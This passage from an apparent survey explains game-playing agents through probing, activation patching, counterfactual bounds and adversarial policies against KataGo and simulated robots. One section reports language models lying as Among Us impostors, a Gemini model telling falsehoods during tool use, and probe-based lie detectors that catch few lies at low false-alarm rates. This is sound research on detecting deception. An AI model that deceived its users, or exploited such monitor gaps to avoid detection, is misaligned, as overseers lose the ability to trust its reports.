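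These problems affect the published results. In a task where three agents spread out over landmarks, the group's average result was −73.4 and the index was 0.461, which Weinberg describes as the strongest emergence in the study. When results are negative, the printed formula divides by a negative number and reverses the sign, so 0.461 would mean that the group did worse than the sum of its members. The program may have divided by absolute values instead, but even then the interpretation is doubtful, because all three agents had negative attribution scores, so replacing any of them with a random one would have improved the result.

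In the only task with an opponent, two predators chase prey. The predators' average result was 0, and the formula gives an index of −1 whenever the group scores 0 and the separate results add up to a positive number, however small. Weinberg nevertheless interprets the task's index of −1.000 as severe interference.

Even a corrected index would measure how much agents depend on each other, not whether their behaviour is emergent. Two programmed robots that have to turn two keys at once have a large interaction, although their programmer wrote every move. Conversely, a lone agent can discover a tactic that nobody programmed. Weinberg's agents followed hand-written greedy rules, so none of their behaviour could have emerged from training. To study emergence, one could measure the interaction in saved copies of a team from different stages of training and check when the agents began to depend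 on each other.

### Why probabilities don't settle a counterfactual

Some replays use a model of the game instead of the game itself. The model usually gives transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state after each action. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) explain in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* that many structural causal models can share the same transition probabilities but give different counterfactual answers.

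In the two-gate game, for example, suppose the recordings show which gate the attacker chose and whether it got through, but not where the guard stood. At equilibrium, the attacker gets through one time in three on the left and two times in three on the right. In one round it goes left and the guard blocks it, and we want to know whether it would have got through on the right.

Before the attacker moves, the left and right gates can each be open or blocked, which gives four possible situations. Three causal models assign different probabilities to these situations. The first has a single guard, as in the real game. The second uses a separate random draw for each gate. In the third, both gates depend on the same random draw, and the right gate is open whenever the left one is.

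| Left gate / right gate | Single guard | Separate luck | Shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open / open | 0 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Open / blocked | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Blocked / open | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Blocked / blocked | 0 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| **Chance that right was open, given that left was blocked** | **1** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

In all three models, the left gate is open a third of the time and the right gate two thirds of the time, so nobody could distinguish the models from such recordings, however many there were. But the answer to the counterfactual question ranges from 1/2 to 1 depending on the model.

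Many earlier methods avoid the problem by choosing one causal model, often the standard Gumbel-max model. Lally and colleagues instead calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any compatible model allows. Let *a* be the probability of what actually happened, and *b* the probability of the other outcome after the other action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)/*a* and min(*a*, *b*)/*a*. In the example, *a* and *b* are both 2/3, which gives a range of 1/2 to 1.

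The probabilities are also uncertain if they are estimated from a limited number of recordings. Suppose *a* and *b* could each be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.7. The lowest answer then falls to (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/0.6 = 1/3, and the range becomes 1/3 to 1. Lally and colleagues derive formulas that account for both kinds of uncertainty. The formulas save a great deal of computation, because the number of hidden situations grows extremely fast, reaching 10⁴⁰ with only 10 states and 4 actions.

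The bounds for single steps can be combined to cover a whole game. Lally and colleagues use them to search for the smallest number of changed actions that would have led to a good enough result under every compatible causal model. For a lost game, this would identify a few changes that could have saved it. If the result is good enough even under the most pessimistic model, the conclusion doesn't depend on which compatible model is chosen.

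Over many steps, however, the ranges can grow until they are almost useless. To keep them narrow, Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. One, counterfactual monotonicity, includes the rule that an outcome that was possible but didn't happen can't be more likely in the counterfactual than it normally is. This is reasonable for a patient who did badly on one treatment, since the same patient may well be hard to treat with another. In the example, the rule limits the chance of getting through on the right to at most 2/3.

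But the true answer is 1, because a guard who blocked the left gate can't have been at the right one. The assumption therefore rules out the true answer. This probably happens often in contests, where an action can fail because the opponent prepared for it and left something else undefended. Lally and colleagues developed the method for a single decision-maker, and it treats everything else as hidden chance. The model should instead include the opponent's choice as a variable. Once the recordings include the guard's position, there is only one possible answer.

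Replaying the actual game program with the same random numbers also gives a single answer, but that answer can depend on an arbitrary detail of the code. Suppose the program draws a number *r* between 0 and 1 and opens the left gate if *r* is below 1/3. It could open the right gate when *r* is below 2/3, like the model with shared luck, or when *r* is at least 1/3, like the single guard. Both rules open the right gate with probability 2/3, but they can give different replays. Similarly, when a changed decision alters an opponent's action probabilities, the same random number can select different actions depending on the order in which the program lists them. Replaying the position with many different random numbers removes this dependence, but it gives an average effect rather than an answer about that one game.

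## Intervening inside the network

Replaying a game can show what a decision achieved, but to learn how the network arrived at it, researchers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They can read these numbers while the agent plays, or overwrite some of them and see whether the decision changes.

### Information that is present and information that is used

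A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activations. Building one takes three steps.

1. The researcher collects many positions and labels each one with the fact in question, such as whether an attacker is approaching from the left.
2. The trained network processes every position, and the researcher records the activations *z* of one layer.
3. A simple formula, usually *σ*(*w* · *z* + *b*), learns to predict the label from the activations. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, and training adjusts *w* and *b*.

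If the probe is accurate on new positions, the layer contains the information in an accessible form. The probe has to be simple, because a large one could compute the information itself.

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input, to see whether the output changes. It also takes three steps.

1. The researcher runs the network on the original position and on a version that differs in one important detail, and records the activations from the altered version.
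2. The network processes the original position again, but the researcher overwrites the activations in one place with the recorded ones.
3. The remaining layers compute as usual, and the researcher compares the output with that of the undisturbed run.

Ablation is a cruder intervention that needs no second position. The researcher sets some activations to zero. Setting an attention head's entire output to zero, for example, switches that head off.

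A probe can detect information that a network contains but doesn't use for a given decision. Suppose the last layer of a guard's network contains two numbers, *h₁* and *h₂*. *h₁* is 1 when an attacker is approaching quietly from the left, *h₂* is 1 when another is charging from the right, and each is otherwise 0. The guard turns right with probability *σ*(4*h₂* − 2), which is 88 per cent when both attackers are present. A probe would detect the quiet attacker every time, because *h₁* records it. Patching *h₂* from a position without the charge lowers the probability to 12 per cent, but patching *h₁* from a position without the quiet attacker leaves it at 88 per cent, because the decision doesn't depend on *h₁*.

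The same distinction applies to the Generals.io agent that kept capturing castles during an attack on its base. A probe could show whether the network's activations contained information about the attack, and an intervention could show whether that information affected the move.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without human games. Its network outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the result, and a search procedure uses both to examine possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network for concepts that human players use. Some were scores computed by the chess program Stockfish, such as king safety and mobility. The researchers programmed another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

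They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions drawn from 100,000 recorded human games. They repeated this for all 20 layers in the main part of the network and for copies saved during a million steps of training. They used the same positions for every copy, so any change in accuracy came from the network. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw board and others to predict random numbers in place of a concept.

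Probes could read many concepts more easily after about 32,000 training steps, when the network's choice of openings was also changing quickly. From 64,000 steps on, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. A second training run gave similar results. Probes can therefore help show when a habit began, as training records do.

One concept was whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on its next move. The probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer, so the network was computing something about what the opponent could do. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead.

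Even the probes' errors were informative. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search will find them.

McGrath and colleagues state that probing measures correlation, not causation. A probe for queen captures may be detecting another feature that usually accompanies them. Changing the board may not separate the two, because the concepts are entangled. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Overwriting the activations would test more directly whether the network uses the information, but McGrath and colleagues warn that it could push the network into a state that no real position produces.

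### Finding concepts without labels

A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players might not have. They represented a concept as a direction *v* in a layer's activations *z*. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. They looked for a direction with few non-zero entries for which *v* · *z* was higher along the preferred line than along the worse ones, or consistently lower if the plan was to avoid something.

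To test whether each direction represented a useful concept, the researchers had an earlier copy of AlphaZero study positions that exemplified the concept. They kept the concept only if the copy learned to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Another filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because they fit the activations from AlphaZero's games no better than those from human games.

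To check that such directions influence the moves, Schut and colleagues amplified them:

*z′* = (1 − *α*)*z* + *αβ*(‖*z*‖/‖*v*‖)*v*,

where ‖*z*‖ is the length of the vector *z*, and *α* and *β* set the strength of the push. They used puzzles grouped by strategic theme. Amplifying a theme's direction could make the network solve more of that theme's puzzles, and the improvement was largest for directions that had also classified new positions well. This is an intervention, so it is evidence that the network uses the directions. But the themes were known human ones, so the test supports the general method more than any particular new concept.

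The researchers then taught the new concepts to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

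The first three players had 12 puzzles per stage and the fourth had 16, so these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. All four studied AlphaZero's lines, so it is unclear how much of the overall gain came from those lines and how much from practice or easier puzzles.

In one concept, which resembles a feint, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move that would weaken Black's position. The planned follow-up was to retreat the bishop to e3, where the grandmaster had moved it directly. The detour is useful only because of the opponent's expected reply, so an explanation of its purpose has to include that reply.

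A sparse autoencoder is a more general tool for finding concepts without labels.

1. The researcher records the activations *z* of one layer for many inputs.
2. A small network translates *z* into a much longer list *h* of non-negative numbers, called features, and then reconstructs *z* from *h*. Training minimises ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + *λ* Σ *hₖ*, where *ẑ* is the reconstruction. The second term, whose weight is *λ*, keeps most features at zero for any one input.
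3. The researcher looks at the inputs that make a feature large and gives it a name, such as "attacker on the left".
4. To test whether the network uses the feature, the researcher changes its value, reconstructs the activations and lets the network continue.

A feature's name is a guess based on examples, and the feature may also respond to something else. The reconstruction is imperfect, so using it may change the agent's decision even if the researcher hasn't altered a feature. The researcher should therefore compare the altered reconstruction with an unaltered one, not with the original network.

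### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program similar to AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network considers later moves or only reacts to patterns on the current board. They studied the network without the search that normally accompanies it. The network is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads, and represents each of the 64 squares by a vector. A move's probability depends only on the final vectors of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

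The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles with known solutions and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to play the knight to g6.

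The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, a program tried many small changes to the board, such as adding a pawn, and selected one that made Leela switch away from the winning move but barely changed the small network's output. The changed detail therefore probably mattered for reasons that a simple rule of thumb would miss. The researchers then patched the activations of one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the winning move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability.

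In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The researchers compared this with the effect of patching the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move ends. Patching the most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 37 per cent.

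Patching the heads one by one pointed to a single head in layer 12. This head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest weight was the one that sets how much the first move's target square takes in from the third move's target square. In the example, this means information moves from h4 to g6, where the network needs it to choose the knight move.

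So far, this is the same kind of reading as an attention map from FortAttack or Generals.io. But Jenner and colleagues then set that one weight to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The study is the clearest example of attention and causal analysis used together, because the attention weights suggested a route for the information and the intervention showed that the decision depended on that route in those puzzles.

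Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. The researchers inspected attention patterns and found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do this for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then blocked information from the third move's target square in the heads for the piece making that move. In the example, this keeps the rook heads from passing on what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles in this test. Blocking the target square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square instead, had little effect, so the drop wasn't just due to general damage.

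The researchers also trained a probe with the same form as the layer-12 head's attention calculation. It identified the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. This result alone would show only that the information is present in the network.

In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the first and second moves end on the same square, usually because the opponent takes a sacrificed piece. The evidence is weaker for the remaining puzzles, where most effects were smaller. For the layer-12 head the result reversed, so that removing the 4,095 other weights did more harm than removing the one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something else in those positions.

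The study also found little about how the network represents the opponent. The square of the second move, the opponent's reply, wasn't especially influential. The researchers aren't sure why. It may be because they selected puzzles with an obvious reply, or because a winning move remains good even if the network overlooks the opponent's best defence. Puzzles with several plausible replies would better test whether the network compares them.

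Even when a network looks ahead, its move may depend on something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network had "forgotten", to test whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden by another influence. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. Researchers who find a mechanism in one set of positions therefore still need to check whether it determines the move in others.

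### The same test for the Generals.io head

The Generals.io head whose attention often settles on the hidden enemy general is a good candidate for such a test. What to measure depends on how the network's outputs are connected. According to Straka and colleagues, the part that chooses moves reads only the board's vectors, and only one layer follows the head's. The network estimates its chance of winning from a value token. Anything the head adds to that token can therefore influence the moves only if the board's vectors take information from it in the last layer.

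The method for choosing an altered position has to change too. In chess, the researchers altered a piece that appeared in the network's input. Moving the hidden general would change neither the input nor any activation. The experiment has to alter the evidence about the general instead, which is possible because the input records where the agent has seen enemy units.

1. Take a position in which the agent met the enemy in the north and the head's largest weights are there. Make a second version in which the recorded sightings are in the east.
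2. Run the network on the original position, but replace what the head passes to the value token with what it passes in the eastern version.
3. Measure the change in the estimated chance of winning and in the total probability of moves that send the army north or east.
4. Repeat this with other heads. Separately, compare setting the value token's largest weights to zero with setting its other weights to zero.

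If the army becomes more likely to go east, the head helps direct it. If only the estimate of winning changes, the head doesn't affect the moves in that position, but it could still have influenced how the agent learned to play, because training used that estimate to evaluate the agent's actions. If neither output changes, the head may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may carry the same information.

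A further experiment would be to play whole games with these weights switched off and measure how long the agent takes to find the enemy general. Switching off a different head in the same way would show how much of any delay came from disrupting the network at all, rather than from losing these particular weights.

### Detecting lies in Among Us

In the game Among Us, most players are crewmates with tasks to complete, while a few secret impostors try to eliminate them. The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a text version for language models, in which impostors have to deceive the others to survive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also introduced an Among Us environment for language models in 2025, and later researchers have used it to test lie detectors.

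These models are general language models that receive a role in their instructions, and they weren't trained against each other at the game. Their lies can help test methods of detecting deception, but unlike the decoy in FortAttack, they didn't emerge from competition.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 6,464 statements from such games, made by six language models, one of them in two modes. Impostors lie far more often than crewmates, so a probe trained simply to compare the two groups could learn to recognise the role instead of the lie. The dataset therefore includes impostors who tell the truth and crewmates who lie. Because crewmates rarely lie, all 1,616 of their lies come from replays in which the model received an extra instruction to assert a particular falsehood. This separates lying from the role, but an instructed lie may look different inside the network from one that a player chose.

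The dataset also leaves out statements that mislead without asserting anything false. A feint misleads in the same way, so a detector that works on the dataset might still miss feints.

A related experiment shows that a probe can detect a behavior without explaining it. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of a Gemini model using software tools under pressure. The probes read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, rather than Gemini's own activations. The probe for falsehoods almost always ranked a transcript that contained one above a transcript that didn't, scoring 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

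The activations came from a different network, not from Gemini, so changing them would not have affected Gemini's lies. The probe detects a sign of the lie in the text, as an attentive reader might, but doesn't show how Gemini produced it.

The high score also makes the probe look more useful than it is. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the transcripts with falsehoods. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. If the errors were independent, even the 2 per cent rate would produce at least one false alarm in a third of conversations with 20 neutral turns.

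To find out what makes a player lie, a researcher would have to intervene in the model playing the game. The researcher could weaken the direction the probe uses, much as Schut and colleagues amplified their concepts, and see whether impostors lie less. They might still lie, because the direction may reflect a lie the model has already chosen. If they did lie less, the researcher would need to check that they still played sensibly, because a model that produces nonsense also tells fewer lies.

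### Applying these methods to agents that compete

Poupart and colleagues argue for using probes, patching and similar methods on agents that learn together because these methods work on existing networks, whereas agents designed to be understandable may play worse and be hard to scale to large numbers. They suggest using probes during training to see when each agent gains or loses an ability, and sparse autoencoders to group agents with similar roles. In FortAttack, for example, all the guards share one network, and features active in only some of them might reveal a division of labour. Poupart and colleagues report no experiments testing these ideas.

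They also warn that such methods can create an illusion of understanding and often predict little. Overwriting activations may create a combination that no position would produce, so the network's response may be as arbitrary as a Pong agent's on a court without a second paddle. Patching reduces this risk because the replacement comes from a real input, but the combination is still artificial. It is also a mistake to dismiss a part of the network because switching it off has no effect, since another part may carry the same information.

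Poupart and colleagues recommend testing explanations on unusual inputs as well. For competing agents, these tests should include new opponents, because even strong Go programs have failed in positions that ordinary opponents rarely create.

The Leela experiments required a large collection of puzzles with known solutions, and people had to inspect attention patterns to identify the heads. These requirements are a bigger obstacle than computing time, since all the experiments together took about a day on the researchers' machines. A game that requires a mixed strategy has no single correct move whose log odds could serve as the measure. In self-play, the analysis may also have to be repeated for each saved copy of the network, because a head can change its function as the opponents change.

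The chess studies also leave out hidden information, because both players see the whole board. In Generals.io, a feint works because the opponent can't see the main army. To explain a feint, a researcher would want to know whether the agent's network represents what the opponent has seen, and whether changing that representation stops the feint.

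## Training an opponent to defeat the agent

A researcher who probes or patches a network has to choose which positions to test, and may miss the ones where the agent fails. A second agent can search for those positions instead. To train this adversarial policy, the researcher freezes the first agent, called the victim, and rewards the second only for beating it. Because the victim no longer changes, ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to train the second agent.

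In the two-gate game, a guard might pick left, the more valuable gate, nine times out of ten. An attacker trained against it would score 0.9 on average by always going right, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. The guard's exploitability is the best response's average score against it minus the equilibrium score, which is about 0.23 here. In a large game, training may not find the best response, so an adversary's wins give only a lower limit on the victim's exploitability.

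The experiment also tests the accepted explanation of the victim's behaviour. If nothing in that explanation suggested that the victim would lose to such an opponent, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

### The blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to defeat simulated robots that had learned contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shoot-outs by self-play. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many, and had no access to the victim's weights or activations.

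In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary played the blocker and won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a blocker trained by ordinary self-play. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

The runner lost to an opponent on the floor. It should have won easily if it had learned to get past whatever stood in its way, as its earlier games might have suggested. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the loss either, because a blocker that moved randomly and one that didn't move each won less than 1 per cent of games.

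Gleave and colleagues then replaced the numbers for the blocker's position in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical start of a game, so the runner could not see anything the blocker did. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blind to it |
|---|---|---|
| From ordinary self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner does better against the ordinary blocker when it can see its opponent, but much worse against the adversary. Since the same adversary faced both the runner that could see it and the one that couldn't, this is strong evidence that the adversary wins through what the runner observes and not by physically blocking it.

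The attack was weaker in other games. In sumo a fallen wrestler loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent, less than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary is more dangerous when it controls more of the victim's observations. It controlled 24 of the observed numbers with the human-like body and 15 with the four-legged one. But the bodies also differ in other ways, including how easily they fall, so this comparison supports the explanation only weakly.

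They also fitted a probability distribution to the victims' activations against an ordinary opponent, then used it to calculate how likely the activations against other opponents were. Those against the adversary were the least likely. However, an opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely and rarely beat the runner, so unusual activations can't fully explain the defeats. They might be a warning sign that the victim is in a situation where nobody has studied it, although with the human-like wrestlers, some ordinary opponents would have produced the same warning sign.

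Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary lay down where the runner would trip over it, so the explanation of the first defeat didn't apply to the second.

### A ring of stones in Go

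The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns by self-play and combines a neural network with search, much as AlphaZero does. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, and did so during its own search to predict KataGo's replies.

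In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, then passed as well, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing time used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a second adversary, which took about 14 per cent of KataGo's computing time and found a deeper weakness.

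The next table gives the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

In a typical game, the adversary plays badly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passes 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary then builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones, which the adversary slowly surrounds over the next hundred moves or so. In the game that the researchers describe in detail, KataGo had until move 189 to save the ring, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate usually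 stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. This cycle includes an agent far above human strength, a level at which Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to be rare. The losses to amateurs also show that the adversary wins by exploiting a particular flaw in KataGo, not by being the better player. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

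Midway through the adversary's training, an early and weaker copy of KataGo began to lose less often than the later copies. After studying the games, Wang and colleagues concluded that the weaker copy made more unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of these happened to save the group. It probably did not recognise the trap, though that would have been a plausible explanation for its results.

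### Why the ring fools the network

To test whether the ring itself was the problem, Wang and colleagues edited positions to break the ring while changing almost nothing else. In one position from a real game, switching the colour of a single stone altered the score by at most a point and left the best next moves the same, but many copies of KataGo gave a completely different evaluation. Atrey and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention.

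Intact and broken rings produced clearly different activations in two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 of the network. The difference disappeared when both versions of a position had a broken ring. Copies of KataGo that had trained on ring positions also differed from older copies in the same channels. These comparisons suggest where the error shows up but don't establish that those channels cause it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the root cause may lie in earlier layers. Activation patching could test whether the channels cause the error by copying their activations from the broken ring into the intact one and checking whether the evaluation improves.

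David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed a mechanism by which it could overestimate the safety of a ring-shaped group, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network could naturally count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding any liberties on the way. This gives the right answer for a chain of stones, but in a ring of 12 stones with 3 liberties, a total that has moved 24 steps has gone round twice and reached 6. Wu added that large rings probably occur in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand, so training does little to push the network towards a better method. He was over 70 per cent confident in the general idea.

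The idea has two parts, the convolutional design and the rarity of rings, and later experiments help to separate them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program with a vision transformer, whose attention layers can relate distant points directly. The program had the same weakness, so they named self-play as a likely remaining cause. An agent that plays only against itself may never explore positions with rings.

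But self-play doesn't seem to be necessary either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on a million human games, without self-play. Using 24 recorded games by the adversary, they estimated that an attack on this network would succeed 70 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for a similar network that mixes convolution and attention. Large rings are rare in human games as well, so rarity is the factor that best fits all these results. An intervention on KataGo's training also supports this explanation. Its developers started a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games from ring positions, and its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

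### Defences and new adversaries

If people fully understood the weakness, they should be able to remove it. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

- **Ring positions in training.** This is the defence that KataGo's developers adopted in December 2022. The networks it produced no longer lost to the original adversary.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
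- **A different network.** This was the vision transformer.

| Defence | New adversary's strategy | Victim's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions (network of December 2023) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions (network of December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions (network of May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary of the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
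| Nine rounds, separate adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent when that network used 65,536 visits. But training a new adversary often took little computing time. The separate adversary in the table needed less than 5 per cent of the computing time used to train its victim.

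To a human player, the new rings look like minor variations on the old one and are no harder to defend against. The networks had learned to handle particular rings without learning what rings have in common. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this work, KataGo's developer explains that there are a huge number of kinds of ring position, which differ in the size of the ring, its liberties and the groups inside and around it. Any one adversary finds one or two flaws among them, and its training then gives it no incentive to find more.

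The gift strategy instead exploits the victim's failure to account for the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. The victim gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the rule makes the recapture illegal. The network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. It didn't use that information in these positions, since its predictions stayed the same when KataGo's developer switched the rule.

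A failed attack is poor evidence that a victim is safe. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did badly against the newly trained KataGo, which could have been mistaken for a successful defense. The final adversary later beat the KataGo from every round, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. The same caution applies to the mixed network of Ju and colleagues, because recorded games can't adapt to a new victim. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for later networks.

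### Other ways to search for weaknesses

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which needs no training. It searches for game settings in which a fixed policy fails, instead of relying on a single trained opponent, and keeps a varied collection of these settings rather than only the worst one. This variety helps explain an agent because it gives a better idea of how many separate flaws the agent has.

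*When Actions Disappear* (2026) instead lets the adversary take actions away from the victim. The victims learned poker and other games by self-play. In a family of simplified poker games, the adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Victims didn't recover with more training. The adversary did its damage by removing options at important decisions that the victim often faced, so its choices can help identify the decisions the victim depends on. But a real opponent usually can't forbid moves, so these losses don't predict how the agent would do under the normal rules.

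The basic method fails when the agents are teammates, because an adversary that shares the victim's score can ruin it by refusing to play, which reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) prevents this by requiring the adversary to behave in a way that would make sense with some possible partner. Even with this restriction, its method found a partner with which a policy scored 4.6, compared with 240 when the policy was paired with itself.

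### What explanations from self-play leave out

Wang and colleagues didn't know about the ring before they trained their adversary, and nobody seems to have exploited it earlier, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. Such rings almost never appeared in the games people studied.

An explanation can easily miss such a flaw. Suppose a surrogate model is fitted to 1,000 self-play games and describes KataGo as counting liberties correctly. If a dangerous ring occurs in one game in a thousand, the chance that none of these games contains one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Even if one game does, the surrogate will be right in the other 999 and seem excellent, although it would be wrong in nearly every game against the adversary.

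The same limit applies to any method that takes its positions from self-play, including the test of the Generals.io head that locates the enemy general. Recording more self-play games hardly helps, because both players avoid or overlook the same situations. An explanation drawn from those games covers only the situations they reach, and an opponent that learns can reach others.

A local explanation covers only a single decision, so some local explanations hold even when an adversary can defeat the agent. If patching one square makes Leela stop choosing a winning move in a puzzle, that remains true of the puzzle however many games Leela loses to an adversary.

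The reply doesn't work for an explanation that names a concept or a procedure. "KataGo left the group alone because it had counted enough liberties" is about one move, but it implies that the network has a way of counting that should also work elsewhere. Most explanations drawn from saliency maps are like this, because they attribute a learned representation to the agent, as Atrey and colleagues point out. If the agent has such a representation, it should also affect play against an adversary, so the adversary's games are a fair test. Limiting the explanation to "this position and others like it" isn't safe either, since changing one stone was enough to reverse KataGo's evaluation.

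Local methods nevertheless explained the defeats. Blinding the runner and breaking the ring both intervene in particular situations, and they became informative once an adversary had produced the right situations to examine.

### Saliency maps that someone has manipulated

An attacker can also target the explanation of an agent's decisions while leaving the agent's behaviour unchanged. Most research on such attacks concerns image classifiers. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an experiment in which invisible noise distorted a picture's saliency map without changing the picture's classification.

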